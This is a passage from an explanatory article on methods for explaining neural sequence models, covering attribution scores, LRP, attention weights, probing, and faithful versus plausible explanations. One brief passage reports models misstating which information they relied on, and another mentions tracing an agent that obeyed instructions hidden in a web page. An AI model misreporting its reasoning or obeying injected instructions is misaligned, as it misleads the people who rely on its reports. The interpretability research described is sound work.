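# Explanation Methods for the Internal Mechanisms of Neural Sequence Models, and Whether They Make the Models More Trustworthy

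## What is a neural sequence model, and what would count as explaining one?

A neural sequence model is a neural network that processes an ordered series of inputs, such as the words of a sentence, the samples of a sound recording or the letters of a DNA strand. Its output may be, for example, a prediction of the next item or a label for the whole series. The best-known examples are the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, which work on tokens (words or pieces of words). The right output often depends on a much earlier input, so the network has to keep a record of it. The numbers that make up this record are the model's internal state, which is its memory during a run.

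Developers choose the design and the training procedure, but they don't decide by hand what goes into that record. Training adjusts the network's weights, which can number in the billions, until the outputs are good enough. Explanation methods are tools for finding out afterwards what the finished network keeps and how it uses it. How difficult this is depends a good deal on where the network stores information, which differs a lot between the three main kinds (the LSTM, the transformer and the state-space model).

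### Where each kind keeps what it has read

The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network: it applies the same update at every step to a state of fixed size. Most of that state sits in a row of memory cells. At step t each cell follows two equations:

cₜ = fₜ · cₜ₋₁ + iₜ · gₜ

hₜ = oₜ · tanh(cₜ)

Here c is the content of the cell, g is a candidate new value, and h is the output that the rest of the network receives. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The letters f, i and o stand for gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the network computes the gates at each step from the current input and its own previous output (so h is also part of the state). The forget gate f multiplies the old content, so the cell keeps everything when f is 1 and nothing when f is 0. The input gate i determines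 how much of g goes in. The output gate o determines how much of the content shows in h, so a cell can hold something for a long time without affecting the output. Gers and colleagues added the forget gate later, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) estimates that a well-trained LSTM can retain information for several hundred steps.

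A transformer has no cell that it overwrites. It builds a separate vector, a list of numbers, for every token, and each layer reads that vector, computes something from it and adds the result back on:

rₗ = rₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ + MLPₗ

The running sum r is the residual stream, and ℓ counts the layers. Attn is the output of the layer's attention part, and MLP is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. The view of the stream as a shared channel that all layers read from and write to goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). This view appeals to people who want to explain the model because, at any layer, the stream equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far, so an analyst can separate the sum into those parts (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues,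 2026).

Attention is the part that moves information from one position to another. A layer has several attention heads working in parallel (GPT-3 had 96 per layer), and for each token every head computes a query, a key and a value, three vectors much shorter than the stream. In the account given by *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), the query represents the information sought at the current position, the keys of other positions are what the head compares it with, and the values supply the content. The head's output at position t is a weighted average of values:

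outputₜ = Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ·kⱼ/√d)

The better query qₜ matches key kᵢ, the larger the share wₜᵢ, which is called an attention weight. The weights for each position t add up to 1, and d is the number of entries in each key vector. In a language model, the sums run only over the current position and earlier ones. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer and used this restriction in its decoder.

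The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text goes on, so the model stores them in a key-value cache. Later tokens can access earlier ones only through this cache, which grows with the text. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates its size for Llama-3-70B, a language model with 80 layers, 8 sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each vector. At two bytes per number, every token adds 327,680 bytes. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes, and one of a million tokens takes 328, more than double the 140 gigabytes of the model's weights.

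State-space models return to a memory of fixed size. Their update is

hₜ = Aₜ hₜ₋₁ + Bₜ xₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

where h is now the state itself (in the LSTM it was the output), x is the current token's representation and y is what comes out. A governs how much of the old state survives, B how the new token gets written in, and C how the layer reads the state. In earlier models of this type A, B and C stayed the same at every step. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the update depend on the current token, so that the model can keep one word and drop the next. Much of the work falls to one quantity, the step size Δ. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, describe its effect: a large Δ makes the state fade faster and gives the current token more weight, while a small Δ preserves the state and lets little of the token in. An LSTM has separate gates for forgetting and writing; Mamba ties the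 two together. It also computes Δ, B and C from the current token's representation alone, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) points out, whereas the LSTM's gates depend on its previous output as well.

*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) compares the fixed-size state of Mamba-2, the second version of the design, with a transformer's key-value cache. One layer's state takes up as much memory as the cache for 128 tokens in a standard transformer layer of the same width. Mamba-2 models usually have twice as many layers as a similar transformer has attention layers, so the whole model's state is about as large as the transformer's cache for 256 tokens. On longer inputs the cache is larger than the state, because it grows with every token.

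According to Gu and Dao, attention does not compress the context at all, while a recurrent model works only as well as its state compresses it. Explaining an LSTM or Mamba therefore mostly means finding out what information the state has kept. A transformer still has a record of every token, so explaining it means finding out which parts of that record it retrieved and how it used them. Many current models require both kinds of explanation. Transformers remain the industry standard, but *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among released models that combine a few attention layers with a larger number of layers with fixed-size memory.

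### A network small enough to check by hand

Trained networks are poor tests of explanation methods because nobody knows in advance what the correct explanation is. To avoid this problem, Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of several small LSTMs by hand. The simplest determines whether a string of a's and b's contains more a's than b's. It has a single unit, so its memory is one number.

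Hao fixes all three gates open, at a value so close to 1 that the difference does not matter. The equations then shrink to cₜ = cₜ₋₁ + gₜ and hₜ = tanh(cₜ). The weights make g equal to v = tanh(0.5) = 0.462 when the letter is a, and −0.462 when it is b. At the end the network compares h with a fixed threshold of tanh(v)/2 = 0.216 and answers True if h is larger. On the string aaab the run goes like this:

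| Letter | Added to the cell | Cell content c | Output h |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | +0.462 | 0.462 | 0.432 |
| a | +0.462 | 0.924 | 0.728 |
| a | +0.462 | 1.386 | 0.882 |
| b | −0.462 | 0.924 | 0.728 |

The final output, 0.728, is above the threshold of 0.216, so the answer is True. The threshold is halfway between the output for a tie (0) and the output for a lead of one a (0.432), so the network never gets a close case wrong. For bbbba, the cell ends at −1.386 and the output is −0.882, so the answer is False.

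After aaab, the cell holds 0.924, the same value as after aa. It does not store the order of the letters or the length of the string, only the number of a's minus the number of b's, in units of 0.462. A complete explanation of the network is that it keeps a running count, adding one for each a and subtracting one for each b, and outputs True when the count is one or more.

### Three ways to look inside

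Attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Other methods search for some piece of information in the activations, which are the values that units or layers take on a particular input. They often do this by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the information from the activations. Interventions change an activation during a run and record how the output changes.

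On aaab, an attribution method would give each of the four letters a score, and Hao's network is transparent enough that we can roughly predict what the scores should be. Reading the state is also easy, since dividing the cell content by 0.462 gives the lead. To intervene, we can stop the run after the third a, when the cell holds 1.386, and overwrite that value with 0. The last b then takes the cell to −0.462, the output becomes −0.432, and the answer flips to False. The flip is evidence that the network uses the cell's content. Reading the cell alone could not provide this evidence, because a network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Barez and colleagues therefore reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that examine a model's internals and also establish causes by intervening on them.

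Researchers were trying to explain sequence models before the transformer existed. According to Barez and colleagues' history of the field, Elman studied the hidden states of a simple recurrent network in 1991. He reduced them to the few directions in which they varied most and followed their path as the network processed a sentence word by word. In 2015 Karpathy and colleagues inspected individual units in recurrent networks and found some that tracked quotation marks or line length. Probes were popular between 2016 and 2019. After the transformer arrived in 2017, researchers first studied its attention weights and later its circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts that together carry out a task. By mid-2024 they were applying sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions, to models with billions of parameters. Most of the recent tools were therefore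 developed on transformers, and Barez and colleagues list transferring them to other architectures as an open problem.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) define explainable AI as AI that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. The audience matters because an engineer and a patient need different explanations. But clarity is a weak test on its own, because an explanation can be clear to its audience and still be wrong about the model.

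In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) therefore insist on judging faithfulness and plausibility separately. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the output, and plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a human reader. Hao's network, for example, has room for only one number, and it stores neither the total of a's nor the total of b's. It would therefore be false to explain the network by saying that it counts both letters and compares the totals. Most people would still accept this explanation, because they would do the task that way themselves and it predicts the right answer for every string.

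Jacovi and Goldberg give an example of a false explanation that is useful. They imagine a system that shows users a heat map over the input text, supposedly marking the words that mattered to the model. The system actually highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the first kind of map more convincing, so they accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, even though none of the maps reflects how the model works. Therefore, neither better decisions nor users' approval shows that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

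They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation of a large network simplifies it and will be inaccurate for some inputs, so a critic can nearly always find a counterexample. We would like to know how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That seems to me the right standard for anything bigger than Hao's counter, though it makes the evidence much harder to score.

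### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a model when something is at stake. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) separates this attitude from reliance, the act of following the model's advice. A model is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, add that one has to specify what the model is trusted to do, which they call the contract. For example, a model can deserve trust to be accurate on typical cases but not to treat different groups equally.

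Jacovi, Miller and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface is polished. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since both cost money, but the interface does not improve the predictions. If the developers secretly made the model worse, the user would trust it just as much. The researchers call such trust unwarranted, and they propose testing for it by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring again. If the trust does not change, it was not based on the model's quality, and it is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good.

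A plausible but unfaithful explanation, like the polished screen, can raise trust without changing the model, so increased trust alone is little reason to recommend explanations. D. Gunning's earlier definition of explainable AI, which Barredo Arrieta and colleagues take as their starting point, sets a more careful aim, that users should "appropriately trust" their systems. This includes distrusting untrustworthy models. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues list such distrust as a proper purpose of explanation, along with raising trust in trustworthy models and making models more trustworthy. Making models more trustworthy requires developers to use what they learn about a model's insides to improve it. Many researchers assume they can, but Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as largely untested.

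## Which parts of the input did the output depend on?

Software usually displays attribution scores as a heat map over the text. Barez and colleagues point out that different methods can produce very different maps for the same output. Sometimes one of the methods is inaccurate. But two accurate methods can also disagree, because an input can contribute to an output in more than one sense and each method may measure a different one.

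### The formulas

Let F be the number to be explained, such as the score for the answer True or the score a language model gives to a possible next word. The input is a sequence of T vectors, x₁ to x_T, one per letter, word or event. Some methods also need a baseline x̄, a neutral input (often all zeros) that represents the absence of information.

| Method | Score of input t | Cost |
|---|---|---|
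| Gradient | ‖∂F/∂xₜ‖² | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient × input | xₜ · ∂F/∂xₜ | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | (xₜ − x̄ₜ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xₜ dα, with the slope taken at x̄ + α(x − x̄) | one forward and one backward pass for each step of the integral |
| Occlusion | F(x) − F(x with xₜ set to zero) | one extra forward pass per input |
| Shapley value | Σ over sets S without t of s!(T − s − 1)!/T! · [F(S and t) − F(S)], where s is the size of S | up to 2ᵀ forward passes |
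| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | the share of F that reaches xₜ when rules divide it up layer by layer | one forward and one backward pass |

A backward pass, as used in training, computes the gradient of F with respect to every input at once. The gradient for an input measures how much F changes when that input changes slightly. Squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the score can't distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it. Multiplying the gradient by the input keeps the sign and gives a linear estimate of how much F would fall if the input were reduced to zero.

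A straight-line estimate is inaccurate when F curves. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope over many inputs between the baseline and the real one, and its scores add up exactly to F(x) − F(x̄). This requires extra passes through the model and a choice of baseline. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that users normally have no criterion for choosing one, because they don't know the right explanation in advance.

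Occlusion and Shapley values remove inputs instead of changing them slightly. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a reward among players. In attribution, the players are the inputs, and each input's score is its average effect on F over all possible orders of adding the inputs. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (*Bridging Human and Model Attention*, 2026) note that the exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so practical tools estimate the scores from a sample.

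### Scoring aaab

Hao's counting network ends the string aaab with a lead of two a's, which tanh turns into an output of 0.728. With zeros as the baseline, the formulas give these scores:

| Method | Each a | The b | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.273 |
| Gradient × input | +0.185 | −0.185 | 0.370 |
| Occlusion | +0.296 | −0.154 | 0.734 |
| Shapley value | +0.352 | −0.329 | 0.728 |
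| Integrated gradients | +0.364 | −0.364 | 0.728 |

The gradient is useless here because it is the same for every letter, which means a change at any position would affect the output equally.

Occlusion makes the b look about half as important as an a, although the network treats the two letters symmetrically. Leads of one, two and three give outputs of 0.432, 0.728 and 0.882. Removing an a reduces the lead from two to one and lowers the output by 0.296. Removing the b increases the lead from two to three but raises the output by only 0.154, because tanh is flatter there.

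Integrated gradients starts from an empty input and brings in all four letters together, a little at a time. At every point, the letters have slopes of equal size, positive for a and negative for b. The three positive shares and one negative share are therefore equal in size and must add up to 0.728, so each a gets 0.364 and the b gets −0.364.

Both sets of scores are correct. Occlusion measures how the output would change without one letter, while integrated gradients divides the actual output among the letters. Someone who wants to know whether a single deletion would change the answer needs occlusion. On aaab, no single deletion would, since removing one a leaves the output at 0.432, still above the threshold of 0.216. But occlusion would mislead someone who wants to know how the network treats a's and b's.

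Gradient × input has the right symmetry, but its scores add up to only half the output because it uses the slope at the end of the path, where the curve is flattest. Shapley values come close to symmetry because they average the effect of the b over cases with zero, one, two and three a's.

### Dividing up a product

LRP treats the output as a fixed quantity, called relevance, and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the inputs. Each layer should hand on as much relevance as it received, a principle known as conservation. For a layer that computes weighted sums, zⱼ = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢⱼ, the usual rule divides the relevance in proportion to what each term contributed:

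Rᵢ = Σⱼ [zᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ))] · Rⱼ

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Functions that act on one number at a time, such as tanh, pass their relevance through unchanged.

Relevance is therefore easy to divide across a sum. At the last step of aaab, the cell goes from 1.386 to 0.924 by adding −0.462. The total relevance is 0.728. The old content gets 1.386/0.924 of it, or 1.092, and the b gets −0.364. The 1.092 is then divided equally among the three a's.

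LSTMs also multiply signals by gates, and there is no obvious way to divide credit for a product between its factors. If a gate of 0.5 scales a signal of 4, the result is 2, and setting either factor to zero makes it zero. Gradient × input credits each factor with the full 2, so the credits sum to 4, twice the result. LRP needs a rule to avoid this double counting.

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared four rules for dividing relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. "Signal takes all" gives all the relevance to the signal. The proportional rule gives the signal the share z_s/(z_g + z_s) and the gate the rest, where z_g and z_s are the values of the gate and signal. The third rule does the same with absolute values, and the fourth gives each factor half.

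On aaab, "signal takes all" gives each a +0.364 and the b −0.364, the same values as integrated gradients. The proportional rule gives the a's +0.004, +0.014 and +0.028, and the b +0.132. It therefore presents the b, the only letter that counts against the answer True, as the strongest evidence for it. This happens because the rule adds the gate to the signal, a sum that the network never computes. For the b, the sum is 1 − 0.462 = 0.538, so the signal's share is −0.462/0.538 = −0.86, which flips the sign. The gates absorb most of the relevance, so only 0.178 of the original 0.728 reaches the letters.

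Splitting the relevance equally keeps the signs but not the sizes, giving +0.011, +0.023 and +0.045 for the a's and −0.091 for the b. The relevance passes through another forget gate with each step back, and each gate halves it.

The "signal takes all" rule gives an input no credit for opening or closing a gate, even though this can affect the output.

### Tests with known answers

Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit on arithmetic, where the right attribution is known. Each series contained two numbers that counted, at random positions, and the rest were distractors. Fifty networks learned to add the two numbers, and fifty more learned to subtract the second from the first. Each number's relevance score should rise with the number, except in subtraction, where the second number's score should fall as the number rises. The table gives the average correlation between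 each of the two numbers and its score, and the share of all relevance assigned to those two.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Share on the two numbers in subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 1 / 1 | 1 / −1 | 100% |
| Gradient × input | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / −0.988 | 98% |
| LRP, signal takes all | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.985 / −0.993 | 99% |
| Occlusion | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.990 / −0.690 | 25% |
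| Contextual decomposition | 1.000 / 1.000 | −0.259 / −0.500 | 49% |
| LRP, equal split | 0.290 / 0.515 | 0.077 / −0.289 | 42% |
| LRP, absolute values | 0.070 / 0.124 | 0.012 / −0.230 | 15% |
| LRP, proportional | 0.008 / 0.101 | 0.031 / −0.084 | 15% |

Contextual decomposition, a method made for LSTMs, splits every intermediate value into a part due to a chosen word and a remainder, replacing nonlinear functions with linear approximations. Contextual decomposition and occlusion were both perfect on addition but unreliable on subtraction. A network can add numbers without tracking their order, but to subtract it has to track which came first, and it uses its gates for that. Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates make the linear approximations inaccurate. They suggest that occlusion failed because the networks had always been given two numbers in training, so removing one produced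 an unfamiliar kind of input. If so, occlusion correctly measures how the network responds to that input, but provides little evidence of how it processed the original one.

The ranking changed somewhat on real text. The researchers used an LSTM that classified film reviews by sentiment, and removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with the most relevant. They scaled the loss of accuracy so that random removal scored 0 and occlusion scored 100. "Signal takes all" scored 97, contextual decomposition 92 and gradient × input only 66. The proportional rule scored 15 and the equal split −3, slightly worse than random removal. Occlusion's high score is unsurprising because it computes relevance by removing words, as the test does.

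Hao tested five methods (the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP with "signal takes all") on four networks with hand-set weights. Every method produced a wrong heat map for at least one network. Only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched expectations, and only on the counting network. LRP failed there on strings such as aabbb. After aabb the count is zero, so the cell contains nothing LRP could assign relevance to. LRP therefore assigns the whole output of −0.432 to the last b and nothing to the other four letters.

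Two of Hao's other networks detect whether a string contains an a followed at some point by a b (or one of three similar pairs). One uses counters, and the other simulates a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states. The second network overwrites its entire memory at every step. Hao repeatedly deleted the letter that an explanation method scored highest until no such pair remained. The best possible choice of letters requires deleting 42.7% of the string on average, and random deletion requires 96.1%. On the counter network, integrated gradients required 47.5%, while occlusion, gradient × input and LRP required between 62% and 66%. On the state-machine network, occlusion required 52.6%, and the other three methods required about 95%, roughly the same as random deletion.

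Both networks give the same answer for every string. A method can therefore work well or fail completely depending on how the network computes, which users of a trained network don't know. Even occlusion, the best method on the state machine, has trouble when one input can stand in for another. In the string aacb, either a can form the pair with b. Removing one leaves the other, so occlusion scores both a's at zero on the counter network.

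### Extending LRP to transformers and Mamba

In a transformer, the problematic product is the attention weight times the value vector. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. Its remedy treats the attention weights as constants. Arras, Puri and colleagues note that this is "signal takes all" again, with the value as the signal and the weight as the gate.

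All relevance then flows through the values. A token that caused a head to look in a certain place, through its query or key, gets no credit for that. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, give half the relevance to the weight instead. It still has to pass back through the softmax, the function that turns the match scores z of queries and keys into weights w. The rule amounts to gradient × input for that one function:

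R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · [R(wᵢ) − wᵢ · Σⱼ R(wⱼ)]

From there the relevance continues to the queries and keys, though the step does not conserve it exactly. Arras, Puri and colleagues defend this by pointing out that a softmax gives non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of its output cannot be attributed to any of them. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful attributions than earlier methods on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers.

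*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) identifies three places in Mamba where gradient × input breaks conservation. The first is the state update, hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ, because A, B and the read-out C depend on the current token. MambaLRP treats all three as constants. The second is an activation function of the form x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1. MambaLRP holds σ(x) constant. The third is a gate that multiplies the output of the state-space part by another function of the same input. This doubles the relevance, so MambaLRP halves it.

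The researchers tested faithfulness by disturbing the input piece by piece, starting once with the least relevant pieces and once with the most relevant. The score is the difference between the areas under the two output curves. On film reviews with Mamba-1.4B, MambaLRP scored 1.248, a simpler version of LRP 0.961, integrated gradients 0.216, and gradient × input −0.106, the same as a random ranking. With the smaller Mamba-130M, MambaLRP scored 1.978. That score fell to 0.577 without the fix for the state update and to 1.721 without the fix for the gate.

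The equal split gave poor explanations of LSTMs but worked better than the alternatives at Mamba's gate, probably because relevance crosses that gate only once per layer, whereas in an LSTM it crosses a forget gate at every time step. Along the time axis, MambaLRP in effect uses "signal takes all" and, like that rule, gives a token no credit for making the model discard its earlier state.

Researchers keep finding cases where these rules lose relevance. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that earlier versions for transformers ignore the positional encoding, the signal that gives the model the order of its tokens, and so lose the relevance that belongs to position. Writing rules by hand for every new design is also laborious. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules automatically to the graph of operations that standard software already records for computing gradients.

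### Are attention weights an explanation?

Attention weights look like ready-made attributions because they are positive, they add up to 1, and the model computes them anyway. In the late 2010s many researchers displayed them as heat maps, and a dispute followed about whether they explained anything.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of leaving words out. For each input, Jain and Wallace also searched for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found some. They argued that if two incompatible sets of weights go with the same prediction, neither set can be considered the reason for it.

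Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parts, so weights swapped in for a single input may not be ones a trained network would produce. They trained complete rival networks to make the same predictions with different attention, which proved harder than swapping weights one input at a time. On some datasets, fixed equal weights worked about as well as learned ones, so results on those datasets could not settle the question. They also objected that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. Whether the second explanation matters depends on whether the user wants the one true account or just a reasonable one.

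In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the weights more directly. They set attention weights to zero, starting with the largest, and counted how many they had to remove before the decision changed. Larger weights tended to matter more, but with many exceptions, and removing weights in an order that used gradients usually changed the decision sooner. This experiment seems to me the most informative of the three because it measures the effect of the weights that the network used.

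Attention weights can be misleading because a head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight before adding the results, so a token with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is very short. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09. One with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes a vector of length 0.5, although a heat map of the weights would highlight the first token. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the weighted vector. They found that in the language model BERT, much of the attention to punctuation and separator tokens contributed very little to the head's output, because those tokens' value vectors were short.

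Vector length is an improvement, but it ignores direction. A long vector can be irrelevant to the word the model is about to predict, or another head can cancel it. Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, make a related criticism of attention weights in classifiers, which is that they don't show which class a word supports. ALTI-Logit, a method that Arras, Puri and colleagues examine, addresses this by tracing each token's contribution through the layers to the score of one output word. It still treats the attention weights as constants, so it does not explain why the head assigned those weights.

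Mamba has no attention weights, but researchers have derived an equivalent. If we apply its update repeatedly, the output at step t becomes a weighted sum of earlier inputs, where input i has weight Cₜ · Aₜ · … · Aᵢ₊₁ · Bᵢ. In tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, two methods based on these weights scored 0.431 and 0.626 on the film reviews with Mamba-1.4B, better than gradient × input and integrated gradients but much worse than LRP.

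Attention weights carry some information about importance, though Jain and Wallace were right that a heat map of them is not a reliable attribution. The weights show where a head gathered information, and newer methods use them as one factor in a longer calculation. Few specialists now defend raw weights as a complete explanation. The weights remain attractive for long texts because they take almost no extra computation. AttnTrace, a recent tool for finding which passage of a long context led to an answer, computes its scores from them.

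### Long series of events

Attribution in recurrent networks gets harder as the series gets longer. The gradient for an early input contains one factor for every later step:

∂F/∂xₜ = ∂F/∂h_T · (∂h_T/∂h_T₋₁ · … · ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) · ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

*Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) shows that in an LSTM, the forget gate eventually determines the size of these factors. If the gate is 0.9 at every step, the product over fifty steps is 0.005, so an input from fifty steps ago barely shows on the map. Hao's counter avoids this problem because its forget gate stays at 1.

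A faint early signal need not be a mistake, since the network may really have forgotten. Ismail and colleagues therefore built series of 100 steps of noise in which only one block of steps carried information. With the block in the middle, between steps 30 and 70, an LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly, so it must have used the block. The overlap between its gradient map and the block was 0.000. (When the block came at the beginning the overlap was also 0.000, but that network was right only 53.4% of the time, so there was little for a map to find.)

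They found the same effect in brain scans. Their LSTM identified which task a person was performing from recordings that continued into a rest period. The rest period on its own contained no usable information, yet more than 70% of the features with the highest gradients came from it. Removing the top 10% of features lowered accuracy by only 2%. The researchers then used a modified LSTM that has direct access to earlier inputs. When they removed the top features in its map from the ordinary LSTM's data, the ordinary LSTM's accuracy fell by 6%. The ordinary LSTM had therefore depended on earlier features that its own gradient map missed.

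Du and colleagues instead account for forgetting in the score itself. Their method measures how much each word changes the network's state when the network reads it, then multiplies that change by the share that survives all later steps. On aaab nothing fades, so the letters score +0.432, +0.296, +0.154 and −0.154, which add up to 0.728. The identical a's get different scores because the first one arrived when tanh was steepest. This method gives "contributed" another meaning, which is how far each letter moved the output when the network read it.

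Methods that remove inputs do not use gradients. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2021) adapted Shapley values to series of events and applied them to a model at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. The model, a gated recurrent unit (a simpler relative of the LSTM), uses a bank account's history to estimate whether a thief has taken over the account. TimeSHAP replaces chosen events with an average event and records how the model's score changes.

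The median history had about 139 events and so 2¹³⁹ possible subsets, of which the researchers could try 32,000. TimeSHAP therefore works backwards from the newest event until everything older contributes less than a small threshold, then treats all the older events as one item. This reduced the median to 14 items, few enough for an exact calculation, but many histories stayed longer. Over ten repeated runs, the standard deviation of the scores was still about as large as their average, so the score of any single event may be unreliable.

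Across the accounts that the model flagged, the latest event contributed 41% of the score on average and the earlier events 59%. Older Shapley tools score only the current event, so they would have attributed the whole score to it. In one account, the latest transaction contributed only 0.001, while a change to the account settings four steps earlier contributed 0.48. A login and a transfer followed that change, and fraud analysts know this sequence well.

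The client's age also had a high score. Bento and colleagues later audited the model for bias and found that it raised more false alarms for older clients. The attribution had helped the team decide what to check, but the audit did not establish that the age input caused the extra false alarms, because older clients may differ in other ways that the model also uses.

### Language models and long texts

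Attribution is harder for large language models because their answers often follow thousands of words of their own reasoning. A user learns little from finding that the final word depends mostly on the sentence before it. It is more useful to know which part of the original input that sentence came from. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows attribution back through the reasoning of models that read images and text. In its evaluation, each model writes its reasoning once, up to 2,048 tokens, and the researchers keep that text fixed. They then disturb the input and measure how likely the model still is to produce the same text. This makes methods comparable, though it can't show what the model would have written from the disturbed input.

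*Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to conversations in which an AI agent acts over many turns. Such tracing can be used for security, for example when an agent has obeyed instructions hidden in a web page and the agent's owner wants to find the passage responsible.

Other recent work refines the formulas. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes, so it can detect inputs that matter only in combination. It divides long contexts into windows to limit computation, and reports the best results on five measures of faithfulness. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) uses passages whose last word people can guess only after reading the whole text, so a method that highlights just the nearest words should do badly.

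Nearly all of these evaluations rely on removing parts of the input. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes two standard versions. In the disruption test, researchers blank out the tokens with the highest scores, and the probability of the correct next token should fall sharply. In the recovery test, they blank out all the other tokens, and the probability should not fall much. Both tests share occlusion's weakness, since a text full of blanks is unlike anything the model was trained on.

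These comparisons also seem rather easy to win. Arras, Puri and colleagues report that ALTI-Logit, LRP for transformers and AttnLRP each performed best in the comparisons in which researchers first evaluated them. The same is true of MambaLRP and HETA. A comparison would be more convincing if someone without a method of their own ran all of them on tasks with known answers, as Hao did for small LSTMs. Stefani and colleagues compared the maps of several image models with where people looked, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

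A less demanding option is to have the model report which information it used. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tests this by giving a model a question with extra information and having it end its answer with a line listing what it relied on. The researchers compare this line with whether each piece of information influenced the answer. They count an omission when the line leaves out a piece that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when it lists one that did not. Because the line is easy to read, users can readily believe it even when it is wrong.

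## What information does the internal state hold?

Attribution scores show which inputs an output depended on, but not what the network turned those inputs into. To learn that, we have to read the activations. This is easy in Hao's counting network, which has a single memory cell. It is harder in a language model, where one layer has thousands of values and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

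### Training a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a language model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. We run the model on several thousand sentences in which linguists have already marked the nouns and verbs. For each of these words, we save one layer's activation vector and label it "noun" or "verb". Then we train a small classifier, called a probe, on most of the labelled vectors, leaving the language model unchanged, and test the probe on the rest.

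The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

s = w · z + b

and answers "verb" if s is positive. Here z is the activation vector, w contains one weight for each entry of z, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b. If the probe does much better on the held-out words than a guess of the more common label would, the activations contain information about the difference between nouns and verbs. The weights w also give a direction in the space of activations, along which verbs score higher than nouns.

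Hao's network shows how such a result can mislead. Suppose we test it only on strings of four letters and train a linear probe to predict the number of a's from the cell content. The probe will be perfect, because the number of a's in a four-letter string is half the lead plus 2, so the probe only has to multiply the cell content by 1.08 and add 2. For aaab this gives 0.924 × 1.08 + 2 ≈ 3. But the network does not store the number of a's. The probe's constant supplies the missing information, the length of the string. If we give the network the string aa, the cell also holds 0.924 and the probe still predicts 3, although the string has only two a's.

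### How much of the work does the probe do?

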